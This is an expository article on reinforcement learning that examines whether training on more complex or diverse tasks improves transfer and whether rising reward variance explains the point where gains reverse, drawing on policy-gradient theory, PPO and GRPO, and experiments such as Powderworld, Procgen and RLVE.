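# Task complexity and reward variance in reinforcement learning

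## Background: learning from reward across many tasks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying things and receiving a numerical score for the results. Unlike supervised learning, where every training example comes with the correct answer, it requires the program to work out which actions to repeat from many scores, which are often delayed and often zero. Engineers have used the method to train game-playing programs, controllers for simulated robots and, more recently, language models that solve mathematical problems.

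In reinforcement learning, a program called the *agent* acts on an *environment*. At each time step, the agent observes the environment's state and picks an action. The environment then enters a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent picks actions using its *policy*, which assigns a probability to each action available in a given state. In nearly all the work discussed below, the policy is a neural network, so learning means changing the network's parameters. An *episode* is one attempt, from a starting state to an end, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards.

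*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduces CoinRun, a platform game that illustrates these terms. The character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a single coin at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The only reward is a fixed positive one for collecting the coin. The episode ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. This reward carries little information, because an agent that dies one step short of the coin receives the same return as one that dies immediately.

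Most algorithms also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ to the power *t*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses the example γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is then worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, which gives the agent a slight incentive to reach it sooner. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows its current policy. It is an expectation because the policy picks actions at random, and the environment may behave randomly too.

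Training repeats two steps. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy, and the algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. Because the training data come from the agent's own behaviour, a batch in which no episode reaches the coin contains no example of success to reinforce.

The same description applies to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an episode is one complete response. For a mathematics problem, an automatic checker typically gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

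### Training tasks and test tasks

An agent that has mastered one level of a game may have learned to play the game or memorised a sequence of moves, and it takes more than one level to tell which. A *task distribution* is a set of tasks and the probability of drawing each one. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) formalises this idea with a variable called the context, *c*, which is drawn at the start of an episode and stays fixed until the end. The context determines everything about the task except the list of available actions: where the agent starts, what it can observe, how the environment responds and what earns reward. In CoinRun the context is the random seed from which the program builds a level, and for a language model it is the prompt.

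The quantity that training tries to raise is then an average over tasks as well as over attempts:

J(π) = average, over tasks *c* drawn from p(*c*), of the expected return of policy π on task *c*

Reward can vary either because the agent drew a different task or because it made a different attempt at the same one.

To measure whether learning carries over, researchers train the agent on one set of tasks and hold back another for testing. Kirk and colleagues give the standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of games with program-generated levels. The agent trains for 25 million steps on a fixed set of 200 levels and is then scored on the full range of levels. They call such evaluation "zero-shot" because the agent does no further learning on the test tasks. Its performance on those tasks is called its *transfer* or generalisation.

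Test tasks can come from the same distribution as the training tasks, as in CoinRun, or from a different one. A robot controller that trains in simulation and then has to work on a physical machine is the usual example of different distributions. In such cases, changing the training tasks can both enrich the agent's experience and move those tasks closer to or further from the test tasks. This matters when comparing experiments that vary the complexity of training.

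### The generalisation gap

The *generalisation gap* is the average return on the training tasks minus the average return on the test tasks:

gap(π) = J(π) on training tasks − J(π) on test tasks

A large gap is a sign of overfitting, meaning that the agent has learned things about its training tasks that do not hold elsewhere. But a small gap does not necessarily mean that the agent transfers well. Three hypothetical agents illustrate this. Each receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so its average return is its success rate.

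| Agent | Training tasks | Test tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

A and B have the same gap, yet A solves most of the unseen tasks and B solves almost none. C has twice the gap of A and still does better than A on the test. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of zero, since it does equally badly on the training and test tasks. The gap also shifts if the test tasks are easier or harder than the training tasks, regardless of what the agent has learned. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging an agent by its test performance first and reporting the gap alongside. The gap is still useful, for instance to someone who needs assurance that an agent will not do much worse in deployment than in training.

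By this definition, test return equals training return minus the gap. So if test return falls when the training tasks change, either the agent did worse on the training tasks, or less of its skill carried over to the test tasks, or both. The explanation that rewards become too variable to learn from is mainly about training return, so an experiment that reports only test scores cannot confirm it.

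### The policy gradient

Most of the evidence on this subject comes from *policy gradient* methods, which use a list of returns to update the policy network. The policy has parameters θ and expected return J(θ). The gradient ∇J(θ) gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises expected return fastest, and the algorithm repeatedly takes a small step in that direction.

The difficulty is that a game score or a checker's verdict comes with no derivative. The parameters affect the return only by making some actions more probable and others less. A piece of calculus gets around this. Since the derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π, we have ∇π = π ∇log π. For a single decision with return R(*a*) after action *a*,

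∇ Σ π(*a*) R(*a*) = Σ π(*a*) R(*a*) ∇log π(*a*) = E[ R(*a*) ∇log π(*a*) ]

where the sums run over all actions and E denotes an average over actions drawn from the policy. The right-hand side is an average over things the agent actually does, so the algorithm can estimate it by letting the agent act and taking the mean. The general form adds one more ingredient, a *baseline* b:

∇J(θ) = E[ (R − b(*s*)) ∇log π(*a* | *s*) ]

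Here *s* is the state, *a* is the action the agent took in it, and R is the return from that point on. In an episode of many steps, each step contributes one such term, and the gradient is the expectation of their sum. The factor ∇log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction in parameter space that makes action *a* more probable in state *s*. The factor R − b(*s*) sets the size and sign of the step in that direction, so the action becomes more probable if the return is above the baseline b(*s*) and less probable if it is below.

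Subtracting the baseline looks as if it should change the answer. It leaves the expectation alone, provided that b doesn't depend on the action, and Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines*, give the short proof. The baseline's contribution in a state *s* is

E[ b(*s*) ∇log π(*a* | *s*) ] = b(*s*) Σ π(*a* | *s*) ∇log π(*a* | *s*) = b(*s*) ∇ Σ π(*a* | *s*) = b(*s*) ∇1 = 0

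The action probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Giving every action the same bonus therefore favors none of them.

The baseline does change the variance of the gradient estimates. Suppose one state has two equally probable actions, with a reward of 11 for left and 9 for right. A single parameter controls the choice through a standard logistic function, so ∇log π is +0.5 for left and −0.5 for right. The true gradient is 0.5. Without a baseline, one sample gives either 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 or 9 × −0.5 = −4.5. These average to 0.5, but each is off by 5, and half the samples have the wrong sign. With a baseline of 10, the two possible samples are 1 × 0.5 and −1 × −0.5, which both equal the true gradient.

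The condition on the baseline is not a technicality. Suppose the algorithm subtracted 11 after every left action and 9 after every right one. Each sample would then be exactly zero and the agent would never learn that left is better. (Wu and colleagues show that the condition can be relaxed somewhat. If an action has several independent components, such as the joints of a robot hand, the baseline for one component may depend on the others.)

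In practice, the algorithm sees only a finite sample of tasks and attempts, which leaves random error, called *gradient noise*, in its gradient estimate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this noise as the central difficulty of REINFORCE, the classical algorithm that uses a simple formula to estimate the gradient directly from sampled returns. The easiest way to reduce the noise is to use a good baseline. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that, under suitable conditions, the baseline that gives the least noise is the prompt's expected reward, or value. The exact optimum is a weighted version of this average, but Wu and colleagues report that practitioners rarely use it.

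The *advantage* of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the value of the state. It measures how much better the action is than what the policy does there on average. When the baseline b is the value of the state, the sampled difference R − b estimates the advantage. Some tasks yield higher returns than others, so a baseline that is accurate for one task may be badly off for the next, and an algorithm that trains on many tasks needs to estimate the value for each. PPO and GRPO, the two algorithms used in most of the experiments considered here, do this differently.

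### PPO and GRPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which learns its baseline. Alongside the policy, PPO trains a *critic*, a network that predicts the return from each state, by reducing the squared error of its predictions. Several copies of the agent act for a fixed number of steps. For each step the algorithm computes δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where V is the critic's prediction, so δₜ is positive when the outcome is better than the critic predicted. The advantage estimate is a weighted sum of δₜ and the later δs in the segment, with weights that shrink at each step. PPO then makes several passes over the same batch, which gets more use from the data but risks changing the policy too much based on data from an older version of it. To limit this, PPO computes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and removes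 the incentive to push the ratio outside a range around 1, such as 0.8 to 1.2. The accuracy of the advantage estimates depends on the critic, which has to predict returns for every task in the distribution while the policy that produces those returns keeps changing.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as a way to train language models without a critic. A critic for a language model is typically another model of similar size, and because the reward usually arrives only at the last token, accurate predictions for the earlier tokens are hard to learn. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to each prompt, 64 in that paper, and uses their mean reward as the baseline. The advantage of response *i* is Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation), where both statistics are computed over the group's rewards, and every token in the response receives this advantage.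 If two of eight responses are correct, with rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The rest resembles PPO, with the same limit on probability ratios and an added penalty for drifting from a reference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, observes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO, since its advantages come entirely from comparing responses.

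The group mean includes the reward of the response being judged, so the baseline depends on the action. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show why this is harmless. For a group of size G, subtracting the group mean from Rᵢ gives (G − 1)/G times the difference between Rᵢ and the mean reward of the other responses. The mean of the others is a valid baseline, and the constant, 7/8 for a group of eight, only shortens the step. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes how much each prompt counts and therefore what the algorithm maximises. *Entropy-Gradient Inversion* (2026), which calls GRPO the de facto algorithm for training large reasoning models, describes a variant named Dr. GRPO that omits the division on the grounds that it amplifies noise on very easy and very hard prompts.

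Training on more complex tasks, where each task has more structure, improves performance on unseen tasks up to a point and harms it beyond that. *Powderworld* (Frans and Isola, 2022) suggests that past this point the reward signal may vary too much for the agent to learn from. Whether this explanation is right depends on which variation is meant and how much of it the baseline has already removed.

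## The Powderworld experiments and the argument they suggest

The idea that reward variance causes the stall comes from a few sentences in a paper that mainly introduces Powderworld. Frans and Isola built Powderworld as a lightweight test bed where researchers could vary an agent's training tasks and observe the effect on generalisation. In one of the experiments they ran to demonstrate it, an agent's test performance rose and then fell as its training levels became more cluttered.

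### The simulator

Powderworld borrows from online "powder games", in which players build things out of simple elements such as sand, water and fire. The world is a grid of cells, 64 by 64 in these experiments, and each cell holds one element, which can be empty air. At every time step the simulator updates the whole grid, mostly by rules that depend only on neighbouring cells. A denser element swaps places with a lighter one below it, so sand sinks through water and gas rises. Water spreads sideways, while sand slides into piles. Fire spreads to wood, plants and dust, and acid eats away whatever it touches. A separate layer tracks velocity, so wind and explosions can push anything except walls.

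These rules stay the same on every level, so what an agent learns about fire on one level holds on the next. The games in Procgen, by contrast, each have their own rules. Many of Powderworld's rules also involve chance. For example, ice has a 2% chance of melting at each step, so the same actions on the same level can earn different rewards.

A program generates the levels by drawing lines, circles and squares at random positions and sizes and filling each with a random element. In the reinforcement learning experiments, greater complexity means more shapes.

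### Three tasks for a reinforcement learning agent

The agent sees the full grid. At each step it chooses a position and an element to place there, and if the element is wind, it also chooses a direction and strength. Frans and Isola set three tasks. In Sand-Pushing, the agent can only blow wind, which it must use to move sand past obstacles into a slot. In Destroying, it places elements for five steps, and the world then runs for 64 more before the simulator counts the empty cells. Fire works well on anything flammable, and acid works well on most other things. In Path-Building, the agent adds or removes pieces of wall to steer water from a constantly flowing source into a container.

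They trained every agent with PPO for one million environment interactions, using a standard software library. They chose an off-the-shelf algorithm because they wanted to study the effect of the training tasks and not of a new method. For each task, they trained agents at settings of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 shapes and averaged five runs per setting.

The training levels contained only lines and circles. The test levels contained only squares, an obstacle new to every agent, with five in Sand-Pushing and Destroying and ten in Path-Building.

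| Task | Agent's decisions per episode | Reward | Test reward as training levels gain shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sand-Pushing | 64 | Sand cells in the slot | Rises up to 8 shapes, then falls |
| Destroying | 5 | Empty cells at the end | Keeps rising |
| Path-Building | 64 | Water cells in the container | Keeps rising |

Reward on the training levels generally fell as obstacles were added, because the levels became harder. Path-Building was an exception, because some obstacles happen to guide the water towards the container. In Sand-Pushing, agents trained with a moderate number of obstacles scored lower in training but higher on the test, presumably because an agent that trains without obstacles never has to blow sand around one.

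For the other two tasks, Frans and Isola suggest that varied levels teach the agent to recognise where fire or acid will work, and that extra shapes in Path-Building open more routes to the goal. They did not test either suggestion.

They call the peak in Sand-Pushing a task-specific "inflection point", but *turning point* is a better name for the level of complexity or diversity at which test performance peaks. In calculus, an inflection point is where a curve starts bending the other way. An S-shaped curve has one halfway up and never comes down. The distinction matters in practice because the results are plotted against the number of shapes on a logarithmic scale. Switching to an ordinary scale would move the curve's inflection points but leave its maximum at the same number of shapes.

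The location of that maximum is approximate because the settings double each time. If the curve has a single peak and the best result is at 8, the true peak could be anywhere between 4 and 16. Destroying and Path-Building may have turning points beyond 64 shapes, or none.

### Predicting the world instead of acting in it

Frans and Isola also ran supervised learning experiments, in which they trained a *world model*, a network that predicts what an environment will do next. Given a grid, the model had to predict the element in every cell eight time steps later. They used eight hand-designed test levels to measure how well it had learned the rules, for instance whether it could predict sand falling through water or fire burning a vine.

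Richer training data helped throughout. A model trained on 10 starting grids overfitted and failed on the tests, one trained on 100 did much better, and the improvement continued with larger numbers. Mixing lines, circles and squares gave better test results and steadier training than using fewer kinds of shape. Models trained on more elements adapted better to a world of gas, stone and acid, three elements that Frans and Isola had held back. However, the number of elements in the original training made little difference until the models had 100 iterations of extra training on the new ones.

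The world-model experiment that varied the number of lines is the closest parallel to the reinforcement learning experiments. Models trained with more lines made larger errors on new levels of the kind they had trained on, because those levels are harder to predict, but smaller errors on the hand-designed tests. Sand-Pushing agents followed a similar pattern up to eight shapes. The world models showed no later decline over the range that Frans and Isola tried, although before giving the results they warn that more complex data might "introduce variance which harms learning", even in the supervised case.

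The contrast suggests that the trouble in Sand-Pushing has something to do with learning from reward. A world model gets the correct answer for all 4,096 cells of every training grid, whereas a Sand-Pushing agent gets only a count of the sand in the slot. But the comparison is not controlled, because the world model has a different kind of network and amount of training data. In the experiment on kinds of shape, the generator also drew at most five of each, far fewer than the maximum of 64 in the reinforcement learning experiments. A world model does not need to explore either, because it is given its examples, so it would avoid the problem whether the cause is noisy rewards or a lack of rewards.

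### Noisy rewards or missing rewards

To explain the peak, Frans and Isola suggest that it "may correspond to the point where learning signal becomes too high-variance". They report no measurements of the variance of rewards, returns or gradients at any setting. Their abstract is similarly cautious, but the version they submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR omits both the caution and any mention of variance. In that version, they write that greater complexity "causes reinforcement learning agents to struggle", although agents on two of the three tasks benefited from it.

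The caption to the Sand-Pushing results gives another cause for the decline, which is that agents "become unable to extract a sufficient reward signal". The main text adds that reinforcement learning depends heavily on finding some reward early. This is a different problem from high variance. Suppose an agent plays one cluttered level ten times and gets anywhere from 0 to 40 cells of sand into the slot, mostly by luck. Its rewards are noisy, and more attempts would help to average out the noise. If it gets no sand into the slot in any of the ten attempts, its rewards have no variance to average out, and it needs easier levels or a better way of exploring.

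Either problem could produce the curve that Frans and Isola found. Lower training reward at high complexity does not distinguish between them, because both would lower it, and so would the greater difficulty of cluttered levels.

### The variance explanation as an argument

Frans and Isola make the suggestion about variance several times but never spell it out, and it depends on several claims, any of which might be false. Written out as an argument, it has four premises:

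1. Training on richer tasks improves transfer, provided that the agent still learns its training tasks well.
2. Richer tasks also raise the variance of reward.
3. The higher the variance of reward, the more samples an agent needs in order to learn equally well.
4. With a fixed training budget, this cost eventually outweighs the gain in transfer.

If all four premises are true, test performance will stop improving at some level of complexity and then decline. Each premise could fail on its own, so the following sections provide a separate test for each.

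The second premise has some direct support from another setting. *ToolSample* (2025), a study of language models that learn to call software tools, found that reward variance rose with the number of tools and the number of parameters per tool. Mean reward fell, however, so the extra tools may have raised the variance just by making the tasks harder. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). A drop in the success rate from 90% to 60% therefore raises the variance from 0.09 to 0.24.

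"Reward variance" is also ambiguous, since it can mean variation between attempts at one level or between levels. In the Destroying task, the reward is the number of empty cells, so an agent scores well on a nearly blank level almost regardless of what it does, but is likely to score lower on a level full of stone. Adding shapes probably widened the spread of rewards between levels, yet agents kept improving. Either variance between levels did little harm, or richer levels helped more than the variance hurt.

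The third premise starts from the fact that the mean of N independent samples with variance σ² has a variance of σ²/N. When the variance doubles, it therefore takes twice as many samples to estimate the mean equally well. A policy gradient estimate is also an average. The premise depends on the assumption that variance in the rewards carries over into this estimate, even though the algorithm subtracts a baseline first.

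The fourth premise is about relative size, so it is the hardest to establish. The first three could all be true without any turning point, as long as the gain in transfer stayed ahead of the cost. A made-up example shows how a peak can arise. Let *k* be the number of shapes, and suppose that each doubling of *k* adds 10 points to test performance. Suppose also that the variance grows in proportion to *k*, and that noise subtracts points in proportion to the variance divided by the number of samples. If that comes to 2*k* points under the current budget, then

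test performance = 20 + 10 log₂ *k* − 2*k*

Doubling the budget halves the loss, to *k* points.

| Shapes (*k*) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original budget | 18 | 26 | 32 | 34 | 28 | 6 |
| Double budget | 19 | 28 | 36 | 42 | 44 | 38 |

Performance peaks at 8 shapes with the original training budget and at 16 with double that budget. So if noise causes the decline, longer training should move the peak towards greater complexity. Frans and Isola used a single budget, so we cannot tell from their results whether it does. Even a clear shift would not prove that noise is the cause, because it would also occur if agents simply needed longer to learn harder levels.

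### How far the experiments reach

The evidence for a turning point in Powderworld comes from one task out of three, and from one algorithm with one batch size (256), one learning rate and one small network. The network had two convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns in the grid, followed by two fully connected layers. A larger network might have kept improving past eight shapes. Frans and Isola expect that other learning methods may cope better with the added complexity.

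The training was also short. At 64 steps per episode, one million interactions come to about 15,600 attempts at Sand-Pushing, each on a newly generated level. The standard Procgen protocol allows 25 million steps. Destroying requires only five decisions per episode, so if only those count towards the million, its agents had 200,000 attempts. The extra attempts alone could explain why they coped with levels that were too hard for the Sand-Pushing agents, even without a difference in variance.

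Adding shapes also raised the difficulty of the task along with its complexity, because extra obstacles block the sand and a given policy succeeds less often. To isolate the effect of variance, an experimenter would need levels that differ in variance but are equally difficult.

Diversity probably changed too. In the world-model experiments, the number of lines was a maximum, so a setting of four produced levels with zero to four lines. The reinforcement learning tasks use the same generator, and if they follow the same convention, the highest setting mixes nearly empty levels with very crowded ones. For instance, a count drawn evenly from 0 to 64 is eight or less about one time in seven. Agents at that setting would have had some easy levels to learn from, but these would have made up only a small share of their limited training.

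Part of the decline could also come from a growing mismatch between the training and test levels, since eight lines and circles are closer in number to the five squares in the test levels than 64 are.

### Later uses and similar results

No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with 0 to 64 shapes. *OGBench* (2024) includes Powderworld in its benchmark for agents that learn to reach goals from a fixed set of recorded data. The agent has to draw a target picture on a 32-by-32 grid, using brushes that each lay down one element. It trains on recordings of a random policy that draws arbitrary shapes. The task has versions with 2, 5 and 8 elements, and none of the six algorithms in the benchmark made much progress on the version with 8.

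*OGBench* uses these versions as levels of difficulty. It does not vary the training levels while keeping the test fixed, so it cannot show a turning point. Its agents make no attempts of their own during training, so noise in the rewards from new attempts cannot explain why they fail at eight elements. Powderworld tasks can evidently become too hard for other reasons.

Two experiments outside Powderworld found that the most complex training was not the most useful. *Avalon* (2022), a benchmark set in procedurally generated worlds, compared agents trained on basic tasks such as eating and moving, on tasks that combine several skills, or on both. The agent trained only on basic tasks did at least as well as the others on both groups of tasks, including the combined tasks it had never practised. *Avalon* describes the basic tasks as the most effective use of training time, which emphasises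 the training budget rather than reward variance.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for language models trained with PPO on text-based games. Training on an intermediate setting, with a large map and few objects, produced the largest average gains across other games. On games with the same large map and many more objects, these agents improved by 48%, as much as agents trained directly on those games. This fits the first half of the argument, that training on moderately rich tasks can carry over to richer ones, but it leaves open why training with more objects brought no further benefit.

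## When richer training tasks improve transfer

The first premise of the variance argument is that training on richer tasks improves transfer, as long as the agent still learns its training tasks well. The evidence for this premise is much better for some meanings of "richer" than for others.

### Three ways to enrich training

A language model might train on 100 problems that each involve sorting a list of five numbers. An experimenter could enrich this training set by changing any one of three quantities while keeping the other two fixed.

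| Training set | Problems | Kinds of problem | Numbers per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: sort 100 lists | 100 | 1 | 5 |
| More instances: sort 10,000 lists | 10,000 | 1 | 5 |
| More kinds: sort 50 lists and add up 50 others | 100 | 2 | 5 |
| More structure: sort 100 longer lists | 100 | 1 | 20 |

Adding lists or kinds of problem increases *task diversity*, the number of different tasks or kinds of task in the distribution. Making the lists longer increases *task complexity*, the amount of structure in a single task.

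*Task difficulty* is how rarely the current policy succeeds, so it depends on the learner as well as the task. Sorting a list of 20 numbers is equally complex throughout training, but it becomes less difficult as the model improves. Complexity usually makes a task more difficult, but in Powderworld's Path-Building task, extra obstacles sometimes guided the water to the container. Diversity can change difficulty too. If the model finds addition harder than sorting, replacing half of the sorting problems with addition lowers its average success rate, and any change in transfer could come from either the variety or the difficulty.

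### More levels of the same game

The best-controlled experiments enrich training by adding instances of a task. In the paper that introduced CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on nine sets of levels. Eight sets contained between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth was practically unlimited, so its agent met a new level in every episode. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times with newly generated levels.

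Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, and those trained on 16,000 still overfitted noticeably. The agent with unlimited levels saw about two million and did best on the test. If the others played a similar number of episodes, an agent with 100 levels played each about 20,000 times, and one with 16,000 played each about 125 times.

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) extended the experiment to the 16 Procgen games. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with four runs per set. In almost every game, the agents overfitted strongly to the small sets and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap.

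In this design, every set gets the same training budget, and all the levels of a game come from one generator. Apart from chance differences, a large set is therefore no more complex than a small one and no more difficult for a given policy. With a larger set, the agent trains on more levels and sees each one less often.

The same paper also tested agents that trained with very little variety. Every episode began on the same level, success took the agent to the next level in a fixed sequence, and failure ended the episode. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

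### Why training scores rose too

In many Procgen games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also raised the agents' scores on the training levels. In supervised learning, training performance commonly falls as the training set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. The CoinRun paper had already reported the same effect as in Procgen in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant of the game in which the agent has to explore larger levels to find several coins.

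In these games, training on extra levels raised training scores and narrowed the generalisation gap, and both effects improved test scores. Variety therefore does not always make the training tasks harder to learn.

Both papers explain the effect as an "implicit curriculum". A curriculum is an ordering of training tasks, usually from easy to hard. Nobody orders the levels in Procgen, but their difficulty varies widely, so an order can emerge as the agent learns. At first, the agent earns reward only on the easiest levels. If it learns a general skill from them, such as jumping over a gap, it starts to succeed on slightly harder levels, where it learns further skills. With few training levels, the agent can instead memorise the moves for the easy ones, which don't help on other levels.

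Suppose 1% of levels are easy enough for an untrained agent to win occasionally. A random set of 100 levels contains one of them on average, and more than a third of such sets contain none. A set of 10,000 contains about 100. On average, the agent meets an easy level equally often with either set size. But it can memorise the moves that win a single easy level, while learning to jump is a better way to win 100 of them.

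The Procgen paper has some evidence that a lack of variety can make rewards harder to find. For each of eight games, the researchers chose one level on which a random agent would almost never reach a reward. PPO agents trained on that level alone still had an average return of zero after 200 million steps. A typical small set of levels would be less extreme, because the researchers chose these for being hard to explore. They did not test the curriculum explanation directly, for instance by checking whether training scores still rise with the number of levels when all the levels are equally difficult.

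Increasing the number of training levels from 100 to 10,000 barely changes how much rewards differ between levels, so the result does not test the second premise, that richer tasks raise the variance of reward. For a given policy, the expected variance in average reward between N randomly drawn levels is (N − 1)/N times the variance across all the levels the generator can produce, or 99% of the full variance for 100 levels and 99.99% for 10,000. Procgen shows that adding levels improves transfer, but it cannot show what happens when enrichment makes rewards more variable.

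Richer training tasks improve transfer only if the agent can still learn them, which depends partly on its network and algorithm. A small network often used for Atari games almost completely failed to learn Procgen, while larger networks did better in both training and testing. The Powderworld agents also had a small network. On Procgen, the PPO algorithm performed more consistently than Rainbow.

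### More kinds of task

A program can generate endless new sorting problems, so a language model that trains on them cannot memorise the answers. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model still benefits from more kinds of problem. They wrote 400 "environments", each a program that generates problems of one kind and checks the answers. The problems include sorting lists, solving Sudoku puzzles, integrating functions and finding paths through graphs.

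The researchers set aside 50 environments for testing and drew 50 problems from each. From the rest, they built collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 training environments, each containing all the smaller ones. They trained four models on each collection with identical settings. One was a base model with 7 billion parameters, and the other three were 1.5-billion-parameter models that already had some training in reasoning. All four did better on the 50 unseen environments with each larger collection. Since even one environment supplies unlimited problems, the improvement did not come from having more data.

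To keep the problems at a suitable difficulty, each environment has a numbered level that controls how complex they are. In the sorting environment, for example, a higher level means a longer list. Zeng and colleagues call it a "difficulty level", but it describes the problem and not the model's success rate. Training adjusts the levels as follows:

1. Every environment starts at level 0.
2. The program draws the level of each new problem at random from the environment's current range.
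3. It records how often the model succeeds at the top level of the range.
4. After a minimum number of attempts, it checks this record. If the model got at least 90% right, the top level rises by one.
5. The range covers at most four levels, so the easiest ones drop out as the top rises.

Each environment has its own range and its own record. Complexity therefore rises at whatever pace keeps difficulty roughly steady.

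Difficulty matters so much here because of the algorithm, a variant of GRPO called DAPO. It learns by comparing attempts at the same problem, so a group of attempts that all receive the same reward, called a *silent group*, gives no update. DAPO discards silent groups and draws new problems until it has a full batch.

Zeng and colleagues compared the adaptive rule with fixed ranges of levels, using sorting and multiplication. With levels 0 to 1, the model mastered every problem, and eventually all the answers in each group earned the same reward, so the groups gave no learning signal. With levels 0 to 100, some groups remained useful, but far fewer than under the adaptive rule. Most of that range was too hard for the model, because a level-*d* list has roughly 3 × 1.1ᵈ numbers, which is about 20 at level 20 and about 41,000 at level 100. The adaptive rule also led to better results on the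 50 unseen environments.

The comparison gave the same result with 256 environments at once. After 400 training steps under the adaptive rule, the top level ranged from 0 to 12 across environments. Training on levels 0 to 20 in every environment gave worse results for all four models, although that range included every level the adaptive runs had reached. Both cases used the same kinds of task, so variety alone was not enough, and the model also needed problems it could solve only some of the time.

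The scaling experiment has two weaknesses as a test of variety. First, runs with identical settings may use different amounts of compute, because a run with more silent groups has to generate more attempts to fill each batch. Second, task complexity probably differed between runs. A model that trains on one environment can climb its levels quickly, but a model that trains on 256 gets less than half a percent of its practice in each, so it was probably solving simpler problems of each kind. Even so, performance improved steadily over this wide range, in four models and on kinds of task that none of them had trained on. This is the strongest evidence that more kinds of task help language models that learn from reward.

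In a separate experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original training data gained an average of 3.37 percentage points across six benchmarks when it trained on all 400 environments. Continuing the original training added only 0.49 points and used more than three times the compute. The two datasets differed in many ways, including the adaptive levels, so it is unclear how much of the extra gain came from variety.

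### Dividing a fixed number of problems

A stricter test is to add kinds of task without adding data. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with programming problems in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*. They trained one model on 20,000 problems in which it had to write a program from a description and some examples. They trained another on 5,000 of these and 5,000 each of three other kinds: predicting a program's output, finding an input that leads to a given output, and finding an input that makes a test fail.

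The model trained on the mixture scored higher on two mathematics benchmarks than the model trained on one kind of problem, even though none of the training problems were mathematics problems as such. On a coding benchmark, the model trained on one kind of problem did slightly better with one try per problem, and the model trained on the mixture did better with ten. Both models trained on the same number of problems, but the difficulty of those problems may have differed. Sancaktar and colleagues matched difficulty in some of their other comparisons but do not describe doing so in this one.

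They also found that adding more problems of the same kind had stopped helping much. A model trained on 81,000 real coding problems gained little over one trained on 25,000. Adding 20,000 synthetic problems to the 25,000 real ones did help, even though the model wasn't trained for longer and so saw each problem less often. On most coding measures, this mixture of 45,000 beat the 81,000 real problems. The synthetic problems had a different format and were based on random snippets of code, so they probably added variety that more real contest problems did not.

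Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Forge*, make a stronger claim but have weaker evidence for it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, and measured its average score on five benchmarks from other areas. They increased the number of problem types, apparently while keeping the total number of training problems fixed.

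| Kinds of training task | Average score on other benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50.4 |
| 3 | 53.0 |
| 5 | 52.9 |
| 7 | 53.1 |
| 10 | 53.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the diversity of tasks drives generalisation more than the quantity of data. But going from three kinds of task to ten added only 0.6 points to the average score across five benchmarks, and they report no repeated runs to show how much that score varies by chance. One of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, has just 198 questions, so a score of 37% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, which adds 0.7 points of error to the average. Some of this error cancels out when models are compared, because they all answer the same questions, but training adds more randomness.

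In another set of their runs, which trained only on the route-finding task, changing the mix and order of easy and hard problems moved the average score between 51.5 and 52.9, a spread of 1.4 points with no change in the number of tasks. The best of these runs gained 2.5 points, compared with 3.2 for training on all ten tasks. Training on even one optimisation task seems to help with other benchmarks, but the evidence that ten are better than three is very weak.

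### Gains that come from imitation

Some studies of richer training tasks combine reinforcement learning with imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce recorded solutions. Imitation does not depend on rewards from the model's own attempts, so a benefit from task variety during imitation is not evidence of how variable rewards affect reinforcement learning.

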